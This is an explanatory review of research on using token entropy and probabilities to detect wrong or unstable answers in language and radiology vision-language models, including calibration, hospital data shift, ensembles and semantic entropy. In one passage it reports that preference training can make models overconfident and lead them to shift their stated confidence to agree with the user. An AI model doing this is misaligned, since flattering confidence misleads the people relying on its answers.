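The probabilities were mostly overconfident, and the more accurate models were not significantly better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21). But accuracy and the AUROC of the probability had a correlation of 0.83. Fazla and colleagues found the same pattern for medical images. Plaut and colleagues expect error detection to improve as models improve, even if calibration doesn't. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, so this is still a prediction for today's models.

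SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but their AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.757, respectively, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in AUROC between models. The study didn't test whether differences in training were responsible.

The raw logit did worse than the probability in 10 of the 12 models where both were available. This is unsurprising, because the probability depends only on the differences between logits. A logit of 20 can mean near certainty on one question and a tie on another.

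AUROC also varied by benchmark, averaging 0.719 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge but only 0.579 on WinoGrande, which asks who or what a blank in a sentence refers to. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's questions trick the models, but lucky guesses are a simpler explanation. WinoGrande has two options per question, so the models' average accuracy of 59.3% is not far above guessing. For a model that either knows the answer or guesses, the earlier formula gives a maximum AUROC at this accuracy of 0.66 with two options and 0.89 with four.

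The two instructions gave similar AUROCs, so the probability's usefulness doesn't seem to depend much on how the prompt introduces the question. But Plaut and colleagues don't report how often individual answers changed between the two, so the comparison can't show whether low probabilities predict flips.

They conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty information without erasing it. But they tested only fine-tuned models, and relied on Kadavath and colleagues for the claim that models are well calibrated before fine-tuning. A direct test has to compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

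### How post-training can spoil calibration but not ranking

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict text, and then goes through post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, followed by reinforcement learning or a similar method that makes rewarded answers more likely.

These methods have different effects on probabilities. Suppose a model can't tell certain yes/no questions apart, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model by the negative log-probability of the right answer, and the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of exactly 0.7. If reinforcement learning gives one point for a right answer, a model that says "yes" with probability p earns on average

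0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 × p

This is highest at p = 1, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty even though 30% of its answers will be wrong.

In practice, developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. With the standard penalty, weighted by a constant β, the best margin is

new margin = old margin + (reward for "yes" − reward for "no") / β

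where the rewards are averages over questions that the model can't tell apart. For the 70% group, the difference in reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The table shows three equally large groups of questions for a model that is perfectly calibrated at the start, with β = 0.2.

| | Before | After, with penalty | After, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, 60% of answers right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Probability, 70% of answers right | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 |
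| Probability, 90% of answers right | 0.90 | 0.998 | 1 |
| ECE | 0% | 18% | 27% |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With the penalty, calibration gets much worse, but the groups stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. The ranking is lost only when training pushes all the probabilities to practically 1. A threshold in nats would fail much sooner, because the same entropy now corresponds to a much higher error rate.

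This calculation assumes that the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Rewarding something else can also change the order. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in reinforcement learning often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that this training can teach models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user. If a user's opinion raises the margin of a wrong answer, that answer ranks lower among the suspected errors.

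### Measurements before and after post-training

The evidence that preference training damages calibration is fairly consistent. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. The study measured the calibration of an answer's meaning rather than of a single token, and it doesn't show whether the ranking also suffered.

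*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) further trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already had reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.879, and its expected calibration error was only 3.4%. More reinforcement learning left the AUROC roughly unchanged at 0.809, while DPO lowered it to 0.785. Confidence therefore still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones after DPO, though somewhat less well.

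On TriviaQA, the confidence of the models trained with reinforcement learning and DPO jumped where accuracy was near 50%. A model that maximises reward should behave this way, because "yes" has the higher expected reward once it is right more than half the time. Confidence then separates answers that are probably correct from those that are probably wrong, but does little to distinguish answers within each group.

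*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from the same family, Qwen3, before and after all their post-training. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size and with all three methods of measuring uncertainty, so post-training doesn't always make a model's uncertainty less reliable. These results don't contradict the other study, which compared further steps after post-training. Post-training can also make a model better at the task and at following the answer format, which may outweigh any harm from reinforcement learning.

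Results also vary between models and ways of measuring. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, worsened calibration on many measures. The probability of the chosen option was well calibrated in most models but "actively anti-calibrated" in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Plaut and colleagues still found that correct answers tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones in chat models from these two families, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.69, where chance is 0.5. On open-ended questions, some measures became better calibrated after instruction tuning.

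Supervised fine-tuning doesn't reliably fix poor calibration either. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the training data covered all seven benchmark tasks, so the model had practised the kinds of question it was tested on. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration when the test questions differ from the training data. Smoothing, which gives a little of the target probability to other tokens during training, reduced calibration error in every combination of model and dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy.

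## Does the signal survive a change of data?

A hospital will almost never give a language model the same kind of data that its developers used, because the scanners, patients and questions differ. Researchers call this a distribution shift, and it can cause three problems with entropy. The ranking can fail, so that wrong answers no longer have higher entropy than right ones. Calibration can fail, so that answers with a probability of 95% are right much less often than that. A threshold chosen on the old data can also let through more errors than before.

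These failures don't always occur together. Suppose half of a model's answers have a margin of 1 and half have a margin of 3. At the first hospital the model is calibrated, so it is wrong on 27% of the first group and 5% of the second. At another hospital the margins are the same, but the error rates are 50% and 15%. The error-detection AUROC is 0.70 at both hospitals, so anyone who checked only that would miss the change. But the ECE rises from zero to about 17%, and a rule to trust only answers with a margin of 3 now lets through three times as many errors.

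The usual historical reference is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), in which Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared methods of estimating uncertainty under distribution shift. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite it for the point that calibration can look fine on familiar data and break under a mild shift. Ovadia and colleagues also found that methods that average over several models performed surprisingly well. On chest X-rays, however, an ensemble did worse than a single pass, even though the 2019 results would make it the obvious thing to try at a new hospital.

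### From Boston to Valencia

The adapter in the chest X-ray study learned from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston archive, and PadChest comes from a hospital in Valencia. According to the revised version, one pass of the adapted MedGemma gave these results:

| | MIMIC-CXR (196 questions) | PadChest (861 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 91.4% |
| Flip-prediction AUROC | 0.821 | 0.823 |
| Ranking of errors (0% random, 100% perfect) | 77% | 82% |
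| ECE | 10.9% | 11.1% |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 9.6% | 3.6% |

Neither the ranking nor the calibration got worse at the new hospital. But this is a mild test, because the adapted model was more accurate there than at the old hospital, and Fazla and colleagues found that entropy-like scores weaken where a model is less accurate.

MedGemma with an adapter in all 34 layers did lose accuracy on PadChest. Its ranking of errors became slightly worse than random, and its ECE rose from 12.9% to 26.9%. On the Boston questions, it had been more accurate than the other adapted model, but somewhat worse at ranking errors and less well calibrated.

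Overconfidence can't explain all of the better adapter's calibration error on PadChest, because the average probability would then have to exceed the 91.4% accuracy by 11.1 points, putting it at an impossible 102.5%. Some of the model's answers must therefore have been right more often than their probabilities indicated. Temperature scaling corrected most of the error, but the researchers fitted the temperature on 129 PadChest questions, so a hospital would need labelled questions of its own to do the same.

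The first version tested whether a temperature fitted at one hospital works at another. The fitted temperatures were all between 1.00 and 1.01, so dividing the logits by them changed almost nothing. The test therefore couldn't show whether a useful correction would transfer.

Flips usually become more common on the other archives. On SAIL Lab's leaderboard, five of the six models have usable figures for both MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, and all five flip on a larger share of PadChest pairs. MedGemma-27B, for example, goes from 6.4% to 13.9%. On the large question sets of PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan's adapted MedGemma has flip rates of 4.2% on MIMIC-CXR, 7.5% on PadChest and 8.5% on VinDr-CXR. Its accuracy on these larger sets falls from 89.9% on MIMIC-CXR to 82.1% on PadChest and 74.7% on VinDr-CXR. An AUROC for those sets would be a more demanding test of entropy than the one on 861 questions.

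A higher flip rate matters even if the AUROC stays the same. If flips become twice as common and the alarm detects the same share of them, it misses twice as many.

### The same 861 questions, two sets of results

The PadChest results changed so much between the two versions of the study that they almost read like results for different models.

| PadChest, 861 questions | First version | Revised version |
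|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no adapter | 42.3% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy, adapter | 71.7% | 91.4% |
| Flip rate per question, no adapter | 81.7% | 74% |
| Flip rate per question, adapter | 43.5% | 13.2% |
| Flip-prediction AUROC, adapter | 0.711 | 0.823 |
| Error-detection AUROC, adapter | 0.743 | 0.862 |
| ECE, adapter | About 6% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy, ensemble of five adapters | 34.1% | 72.6% |

Everything except calibration improved. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, both AUROCs moved from fair to good.

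The revised paper doesn't explain the differences, but it describes a step that the first version doesn't mention. PadChest stores its X-rays as 16-bit images, which can have 65,536 levels of grey, while MedGemma's image encoder expects 8-bit images with 256. For the revision, Sadanandan and Behzadan cut off the darkest 0.5% and the brightest 0.5% of each image's range and stretched the rest over the 256 levels. The first version's appendices describe 8-bit images that then go through the encoder's standard resizing and normalization.

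Such a step can make a large difference. If the brightness of an X-ray runs from 0 to 4,095 and a program divides it by 256, the image uses only the 16 darkest of the 256 levels and looks almost black. But neither version reports that this happened to the images in the first study, or attributes the new results to the rescaling.

The numbers themselves narrow down the possibilities. The results on MIMIC-CXR hardly changed, although the test grew from 98 to 196 questions:

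| Error rate averaged over all levels of coverage | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, one pass | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR, ensemble | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| PadChest, one pass | 14.8% | 1.9% |
| PadChest, ensemble | 51.1% | 13.0% |

Retraining the adapters can't be the whole explanation either, because the unadapted MedGemma improved from 42.3% to 78.7% on PadChest without retraining. Something about the PadChest test must have changed, possibly the images, the labels, the prompts or the way the researchers read the answers. The rescaling fits this pattern, but other changes might too.

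Until someone reruns the code with and without the rescaling, the revised numbers are better to use because the revised version describes how the images were handled. The first version still helps show which findings are robust. In both versions, entropy predicts flips and errors clearly better than chance, and it predicts errors slightly better than flips. The exact AUROC seems to depend on details of the test that a reader can't easily check.

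### Can the questions be answered without the X-ray?

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, a companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report that 81% of the labels in their PadChest bank of 861 questions are "yes". Their MIMIC-CXR test set is roughly balanced. On PadChest, a program that always answers "yes" would therefore be right 81% of the time, more often than the unadapted MedGemma (78.7%), the ensemble (72.6%) and the model with an adapter in every layer (66.2%).

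This comparison is valid only if the revised study uses the same labels. It probably does, since it also has 861 PadChest questions with paraphrases from PSF-Med, but it doesn't report the share of "yes" labels. The companion paper's accuracies match those of the first version, so they can't show whether the revised study uses the same labels.

If the labels are the same, the adapted model did not just answer "yes" to every question. About 164 of the 861 questions would have the answer "no", and the model made only 74 errors. Even if all 74 were on "no" questions, it would have answered 55% of those correctly.

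That still doesn't show that the model read the X-rays. For the companion paper, the researchers ran every question a second time without the image and recorded whether the answer changed. They then reported the accuracy with the image, separately for answers that changed and answers that didn't. On a yes/no question, an answer that changes goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so these figures also reveal how accurate the model was without the image:

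| MedGemma on PadChest, companion paper | No adapter | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed without the image | 492 | 243 |
| Of these, right with the image | 6 | 7 |
| Of these, right without the image | 486 | 236 |
| Answers that stayed the same | 369 | 618 |
| Of these, right | 358 | 610 |
| Accuracy with the image | 42.3% | 71.7% |
| Accuracy without the image | 98.0% | 98.3% |

Without the X-ray, both models got about 98% of the questions right, more than either scored with it in either version of the study. The adapted LLaVA-Rad also did better without the image (96%) than with it (61.7%). Most of the answers must therefore be guessable from the wording of the questions.

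The paper's examples suggest how this might happen. The correct answer is "yes" for a question about infiltrates (hazy areas in the lung) and "no" for one about any acute abnormality. If questions about specific findings mostly accompany X-rays that show them, and general questions mostly accompany normal X-rays, a model can often get the answer from the question's wording without using the image. But a few examples can't establish that the whole question bank follows this pattern.

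Entropy might therefore detect errors less well at a hospital where the wording gives nothing away than its AUROC on PadChest suggests. In the companion paper's data, nearly all the adapted model's errors (236 of 244) occurred when the image moved the answer away from a correct guess based on the text. This conflict between image and text could easily produce a small margin, and high entropy would then mark the errors. Without clues in the wording, errors would arise differently. The revised study had only 74 errors, and its main text doesn't report how many of the answers change without the image.

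The flip-prediction AUROC is less affected by this problem, because counting flips doesn't require labels. FlipLens also provides some evidence that the flip signal survives a change of data, because its balanced questions couldn't reveal the answer. On the two archives absent from its training data, the model's accuracy fell from 75% to 67–69%, but the margin predicted flips even better than on the training sources, although this model had been trained on many wordings.

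### Why averaging five adapters failed

The five adapters in the ensemble differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the training data. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the adapters' accuracies ranged from 77.6% to 87.2% on MIMIC-CXR and from 52% to 92% on PadChest. The training examples did not determine how the adapters would treat X-rays from another hospital, so their behavior on those X-rays varied with the seed.

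Averaging can't repair this, because it gives the worst adapter as much weight as the best. The ensemble's accuracy on PadChest was 72.6%, almost 20 percentage points below the best adapter. Its ranking, on the scale from random to perfect, fell from 86% on MIMIC-CXR to 62% on PadChest. Its ECE was 7.8%, compared with 11.1% for a single pass, so its probabilities were closer to its actual accuracy, but they were worse at showing which answers were wrong.

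The comparison with a single pass used an adapter that scored 91.4%, about as good as the best member of the ensemble. A hospital that trained one adapter with an unlucky seed could have got the one that scored 52%, and testing it on Boston X-rays would have given little warning. The result favours one good adapter over an average of five, but finding the good one requires labelled X-rays from the new hospital.

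The first version gives results for each adapter, and there the failure was more extreme:

| Seed | Accuracy on PadChest, first version |
|---|---|
| 42 | 78.7% |
| 123 | 44.6% |
| 2024 | 33.9% |
| 789 | 28.8% |
| 456 | 21.2% |

If 81% of the answers are "yes", always answering "no" scores 19%, and the worst adapter did barely better. It must have answered "no" to at least 74% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes". The three weakest adapters disagreed with each other on only 7 to 13% of questions, while the best one disagreed with them on 34 to 58%, so the weak adapters outvoted it. Accuracy also stayed between 34% and 35% when the researchers averaged the logits or took a majority vote.

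In that version, the ensemble's entropy tended to be lower on questions that flipped than on those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.377. This can happen because the researchers tested the ensemble's entropy against the flips of a single adapter. Suppose that adapter gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on one question and 0.5 on another, and the other four adapters give it 0.2 on both. The single adapter will probably stick to its answer on the first question and may well flip on the second. But the average probabilities are 0.35 and 0.26, so the ensemble's entropy is higher for the stable question (0.65 nats) than for the unstable one (0.57 nats), because it also reflects disagreement between the adapters.

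The researchers also compared the answers to the paraphrases with the ensemble's own answer to the original question. The AUROC then rose to 0.636, and 69.9% of questions counted as flips. Only the single adapter answered the paraphrases, so many of those flips would just be disagreements between it and the ensemble. Neither figure measures how well an ensemble predicts its own flips.

The failure may also be specific to MedGemma. In the first version, five LLaVA-Rad adapters together scored 69.1% on PadChest, against 61.8% for a single pass. They were better at detecting errors (AUROC 0.757 against 0.666) but slightly worse at predicting flips (0.655 against 0.706). Averaging helps when the adapters make different mistakes but hurts when most of them make the same one.

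### Noisy, blurred and compressed X-rays

A change of hospital alters many things at once. For the first version of the paper, the researchers also damaged the PadChest images in one way at a time, at three levels each. They added random noise, blurred the images, reduced the contrast, raised the brightness, or compressed the files as JPEGs with a quality as low as 10 out of 100. The revised paper doesn't report these tests. Their results may not hold for the revised model, since the results on undamaged images changed so much between versions.

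The summary measure was the share of all questions that the model answers and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It was 9.1% for the adapted MedGemma on undamaged images.

| Damage | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 18.6% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Blur | 10.0% | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| Lower contrast | 9.4% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Higher brightness | 8.6% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
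| JPEG compression | 8.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that the model is very robust. Its calibration was also stable in every test except weak noise, with an expected calibration error between 3.6% and 7.9%. Under weak noise, the error rose to 17.6%.

But in nine of the 15 tests the damaged images gave a better result than the undamaged ones, and the strongest noise gave the best result of all. Damaging X-rays shouldn't help a model that reads them. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that severe damage makes the model more cautious. The companion paper's results offer another possible explanation. If the model gets 98% of these questions right with no image and 72% with one, then damaging the image may help by removing details that mislead the model. Stability under damage on this question bank is poor evidence that entropy would still work on bad X-rays elsewhere.

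The jump under weak noise is also more serious than it looks. The researchers write that mild noise shifts the model's confidence without changing its answers. Their summary measure depends only on the error rate e and the error-detection AUROC:

average share answered and wrong = e × (1 − e) × (1 − AUROC) + e² / 2

With the error rate of 28.3% and the AUROC of 0.743 on undamaged images, this gives 9.2%, close to the reported 9.1%. To reach 18.6% with the same error rate, the AUROC would have to fall to 0.28, which means wrong answers would usually have lower entropy than right ones. If the AUROC stayed at 0.743, the error rate would have to rise to 49%. The noise could also have produced 18.6% through smaller changes in both. Separate figures for accuracy and AUROC would show which of these happened.

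The unadapted MedGemma was worse throughout, at 23.6% on undamaged images, and about 26% on average under both weak and medium damage.

### Changes of subject in text-only models

For text-only models, the evidence mostly compares benchmarks rather than hospitals. In tests by Plaut and colleagues, the average AUROC was 0.14 higher on ARC-Challenge's science questions than on WinoGrande, a slightly larger gap than between the two versions of the chest X-ray study. A developer who had tested the score only on the science questions would have greatly overestimated how well it would work on WinoGrande.

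Lucky guesses may explain much of this gap, since WinoGrande has only two options per question. A cleaner experiment would keep the same questions and change one thing about them, such as the language. Any drop in AUROC would then come from the new language, or from the model knowing less in that language, rather than from a different mix of questions.

A trained detector is at greater risk of doing worse when the subject changes than raw entropy is. For example, the extra output that Kadavath and colleagues trained on TriviaQA did much worse on a task that involved filling in missing words. Raw entropy has no detector weights to fit to one set of questions, but it still depends on the underlying model. The chest X-ray adapters show how differently models can behave on new data after nearly identical training.

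## Does it work for answers longer than one token?

For a yes/no question, the entropy comes from the probability distribution for the first token of the answer. A model that writes a sentence computes a new distribution for every token, each depending on the tokens before it. A 20-token answer therefore has 20 entropies, and researchers have to choose how to combine them into one score. Generating that answer also takes about 20 forward passes. When researchers call a score for longer answers "single-pass", they mean the model generates only one answer, unlike methods that sample five or ten.

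Using only the first token's distribution would often fail, because many answers start with filler. A model might give a 97% probability to "The" as its first word, 2% to "Yes" and 1% to "No". Rescaling "Yes" and "No" to sum to 100% would give "Yes" 67%, and the entropy over the two words would be 0.64 nats. But together they have only 3% of the original probability, and the sentence that starts with "The" may well mean "no".

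Different sentences can also mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". The first token has high entropy, although both sentences give the same answer.

Paraphrase flips are harder to count in longer answers because two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. Research on longer answers has mostly measured error detection, so it is unclear how well token entropies predict flips in them.

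### Four scores from one answer

Researchers commonly compute one of these scores from a single generated answer:

- Mean token entropy is the average of the entropies at all positions.
- Maximum token entropy is the highest of them.
- Sequence log-probability is the sum of ln p over the tokens the model wrote, which equals the logarithm of the probability of that exact sentence.
- Length-normalised log-probability is the same sum divided by the number of tokens. Perplexity, another common score, ranks answers identically.

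These scores can disagree about which of two answers is more doubtful. Answer A is "The bridge opened to traffic in the spring of 1932". Let each word be one token with a probability of 99%, except the year, which has 50%. Answer B has three words with a probability of 80% each. If every word has just one rival, the scores are:

| Score | Answer A | Answer B | More doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy (nats) | 0.12 | 0.50 | B |
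| Maximum token entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.50 | A |
| Sequence log-probability | −0.78 | −0.67 | A |
| Length-normalised log-probability | −0.08 | −0.22 | B |

The year in answer A has a probability of only 50%, but the averages obscure this because they include nine easily predicted words. If the 50% word were "opened" and the alternative were "reopened", the uncertainty would be about a different fact. If the alternative were "was", it might be only about phrasing. All four scores would be the same in each case because they don't depend on what the words mean.

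Length also affects both measures. Adding twenty words to answer A, each with a probability of 99%, would make it look safer by mean entropy, which would fall from 0.12 to 0.08 nats, but riskier by sequence log-probability, which would fall from −0.78 to −0.98.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings instead of sentences. The model generates several answers to the same question, usually ten. A smaller language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, one adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

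In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (50%), "It's Paris" (40%) or "London" (10%). The entropy over the three answers is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 90% and 10%, with an entropy of only 0.33 nats. If the second answer were "Rome", the plain entropy would still be 0.94 nats, and so would the semantic entropy. (The paper prints 0.31 and 0.16 for the first case, because it divides each value by the number of answers or groups.)

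Kuhn and colleagues tested this on OPT, a family of language models from 2022. On the 30-billion-parameter version, the largest their computing power allowed, semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. It did significantly better than plain entropy on both, and the advantage grew with model size. Just counting the groups gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten answers formed an average of 3.9 groups when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

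But the plain entropy in this comparison also came from sampled answers, so the study doesn't show how much ten samples improve on a score from a single answer.

The compute this method needs depends on how one groups the answers. Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much generation as sampling one, and grouping them takes up to 45 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues used a model small enough that each comparison took less time than generating one token with OPT. They checked 300 of its groupings by hand and found that about 93% were right on TriviaQA and 96% on CoQA.

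In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o both to answer questions about medical images and to group the answers. They generated 15 answers per question and used the share of answers in each group as that group's probability, so they didn't need token probabilities. This cost about $0.72 per question, $0.61 of it for grouping. Running the calls in parallel kept the time to about six seconds, twice that of a single call.

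Keeping only the 334 questions with the lowest semantic entropy raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 76.3%, from 51.7% on all 706. Much of this gain came from dropping questions about abnormalities. On VQA-Med, the larger of the two datasets, the filter kept 305 of 500 questions and raised accuracy from 59% to 79%. GPT-4o answered only 14% of the 125 abnormality questions correctly, and the filter removed 114 of them. Refusing all 125 without computing entropy would have raised accuracy to 74% on the remaining 375 questions.

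### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to estimate semantic entropy without sampling several answers to every question. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict whether a question had high or low semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. Training takes ten sampled answers per question but no answer key, and the trained probe needs only one answer per question.

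The probes predicted which questions had high semantic entropy, with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked almost as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so that version of the warning takes just one forward pass.

The probes detected errors about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong answers when the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. On a dataset left out of training, they outperformed the probes trained on right and wrong answers by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples was still better than either kind of probe.

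A probe can also get a high AUROC by recognising the type of question. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, includes many yes/no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible. Kossen and colleagues think this explains why probes on even the early layers of Llama-2-7B did very well on BioASQ. They found better evidence that the probe responds to uncertainty on TriviaQA, where adding a passage that contained the answer raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

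*FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gets several distributions per token from one run by mixing the hidden states of similar layers with random weights. A second model combines the token uncertainties into one score. Averaged over eight models and five question sets, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for length-normalised entropy. But on Llama 3.1 8B, FLUE averaged only 0.64, while length-normalised entropy averaged 0.77, so the method needs testing on each new model. Like the probes, it needs access to hidden states.

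### The Calibrated Entropy Score

The Calibrated Entropy Score needs only token probabilities. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and the maximum token entropy:

CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

F(x) is the share of reference-answer tokens with an entropy of at most x, so it puts both values on a scale from 0 to 1. If 60% of these tokens have an entropy of at most 0.12 nats, 85% at most 0.50 and 90% at most 0.69, answer A about the bridge gets √(0.60 × 0.90) = 0.73 and answer B gets 0.85. B still looks more doubtful, but the gap is smaller than with the mean alone because A's uncertain year now counts separately. Despite the name, a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of error.

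The reference answers can be either those a judge has marked correct or all available answers. Villani and colleagues tested both versions on ten models and eight question sets, with 500 answers for each combination. Using all the answers, which requires no labels, worked slightly better. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best methods that sample several answers, including kernel language entropy, a refinement of semantic entropy that accounts for how similar the meanings are.

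The paper gives detailed results for two of the models. Averaged over the eight question sets, the AUROCs are:

| Score | Answers generated | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score, no labels | 1 | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 1 | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |

For these two models, one answer was about as informative as several. But the new score's AUROC is only about 0.005 higher than that of length-normalised entropy, while the standard errors on individual question sets are 0.02 to 0.06. Villani and colleagues compared 44 ways of summarising the entropies and report that theirs ranked best, so part of the gain could come from choosing the best of many. They computed the AUROCs on the same answers that supplied the reference distribution, but this probably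 matters little because the distribution uses no labels. All these average AUROCs are poor or worse on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale.

The table's "length-normalised entropy" has exactly the same AUROC as perplexity in all 16 combinations of these models and question sets, so it is probably the length-normalised log-probability under another name. If so, the table doesn't show how well mean token entropy works by itself.

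The paper also proves that false alarms become exponentially rarer as answers get longer, provided that the entropies of an answer's tokens are independent. For an answer of m tokens and a vocabulary of d tokens, the false alarm rate is at most

exp(−2 × m × g² / (ln d)²)

where g is how far the alarm level for the mean entropy lies above the average for correct answers. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a gap of 0.5 nats, this guarantees a rate below 70% for a 100-token answer. It takes about 830 tokens to guarantee 5%. The bound is much tighter if one computes the entropies from only the 20 most probable tokens, but the gap may then shrink too. Villani and colleagues say themselves that the score is weak on answers of fewer than ten tokens.

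### How answer length distorts the comparison

Results for the same method can differ widely between papers. On BioASQ, Gao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.865 for semantic entropy with Llama 3 8B, while Villani and colleagues report only 0.567 with the instruction-tuned version. Differences in prompts, model versions and how researchers decide whether a free-form answer is correct may contribute to this gap.

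*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of marking answers, using four models and four question sets. Some of these methods measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, allowing gaps. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words don't match. With a cutoff of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong.

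Random marking errors would do limited harm. If a is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b is the share marked wrong that really are wrong, Santilli and colleagues' formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the best method still has the highest AUROC.

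Marking errors that depend on answer length are worse. Sequence probability tends to fall as an answer gets longer, so long answers look uncertain. If the marking also tends to fail long answers, even correct ones, the uncertainty score appears to predict errors and the AUROC comes out too high. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, an answer's token or character count was competitive with real uncertainty scores under most word-overlap marking, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. Judging by a language model also agreed best with human annotators, who marked 450 answers.

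Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.3 to grade answers. They got similar results with exact matching, but that also marks a correct answer wrong if it has extra words. Villani and colleagues used a language model as the judge, so their low AUROCs are less likely to reflect this bias. However, none of their ten models is newer than 2025, and error detection may be better in more accurate models, as it was for multiple-choice questions.

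### When the model reasons before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what the entropy at the answer measures. Suppose a model's reasoning ends in "3 inches" 60% of the time and in "2 inches" 40% of the time, and the model then repeats that conclusion as its answer with a probability of 99%. The entropy at the answer is 0.06 nats in every run, but over many runs the answers split almost 60 to 40, with an entropy of 0.67 nats. The entropy at the answer is so low because nearly all the uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model follows, and that is settled before the answer token.

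*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested vision-language models from three families on four sets of image questions, with and without an instruction to reason first. Without reasoning, scores based on the answer's tokens, including mean token entropy, were often the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. With reasoning, these scores ranked answers much worse, even where accuracy improved. The decline was larger in a version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason than in one merely instructed to. Longer reasoning tended to go with lower confidence, so length alone doesn't explain the models' overconfidence after reasoning.

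Agreement among ten sampled answers still worked as a warning and often worked better. For one-token answers without reasoning, sampling only estimates probabilities that one forward pass gives exactly. With reasoning, each sample can reason differently, so agreement among samples provides information that a single answer lacks.

The entropy of the final answer is still somewhat useful for detecting errors after a model has reasoned. *Know What You Know* (2026) generated eight solutions to each of 1,000 problems with two small reasoning models. The final answer's entropy detected wrong solutions with AUROCs of 0.778 and 0.738, compared with 0.745 and 0.700 for the entropy of the reasoning text. However, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that confidence in the final answer's tokens correlated only weakly with accuracy on three datasets, and that confidence in tokens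 late in the response was more informative.

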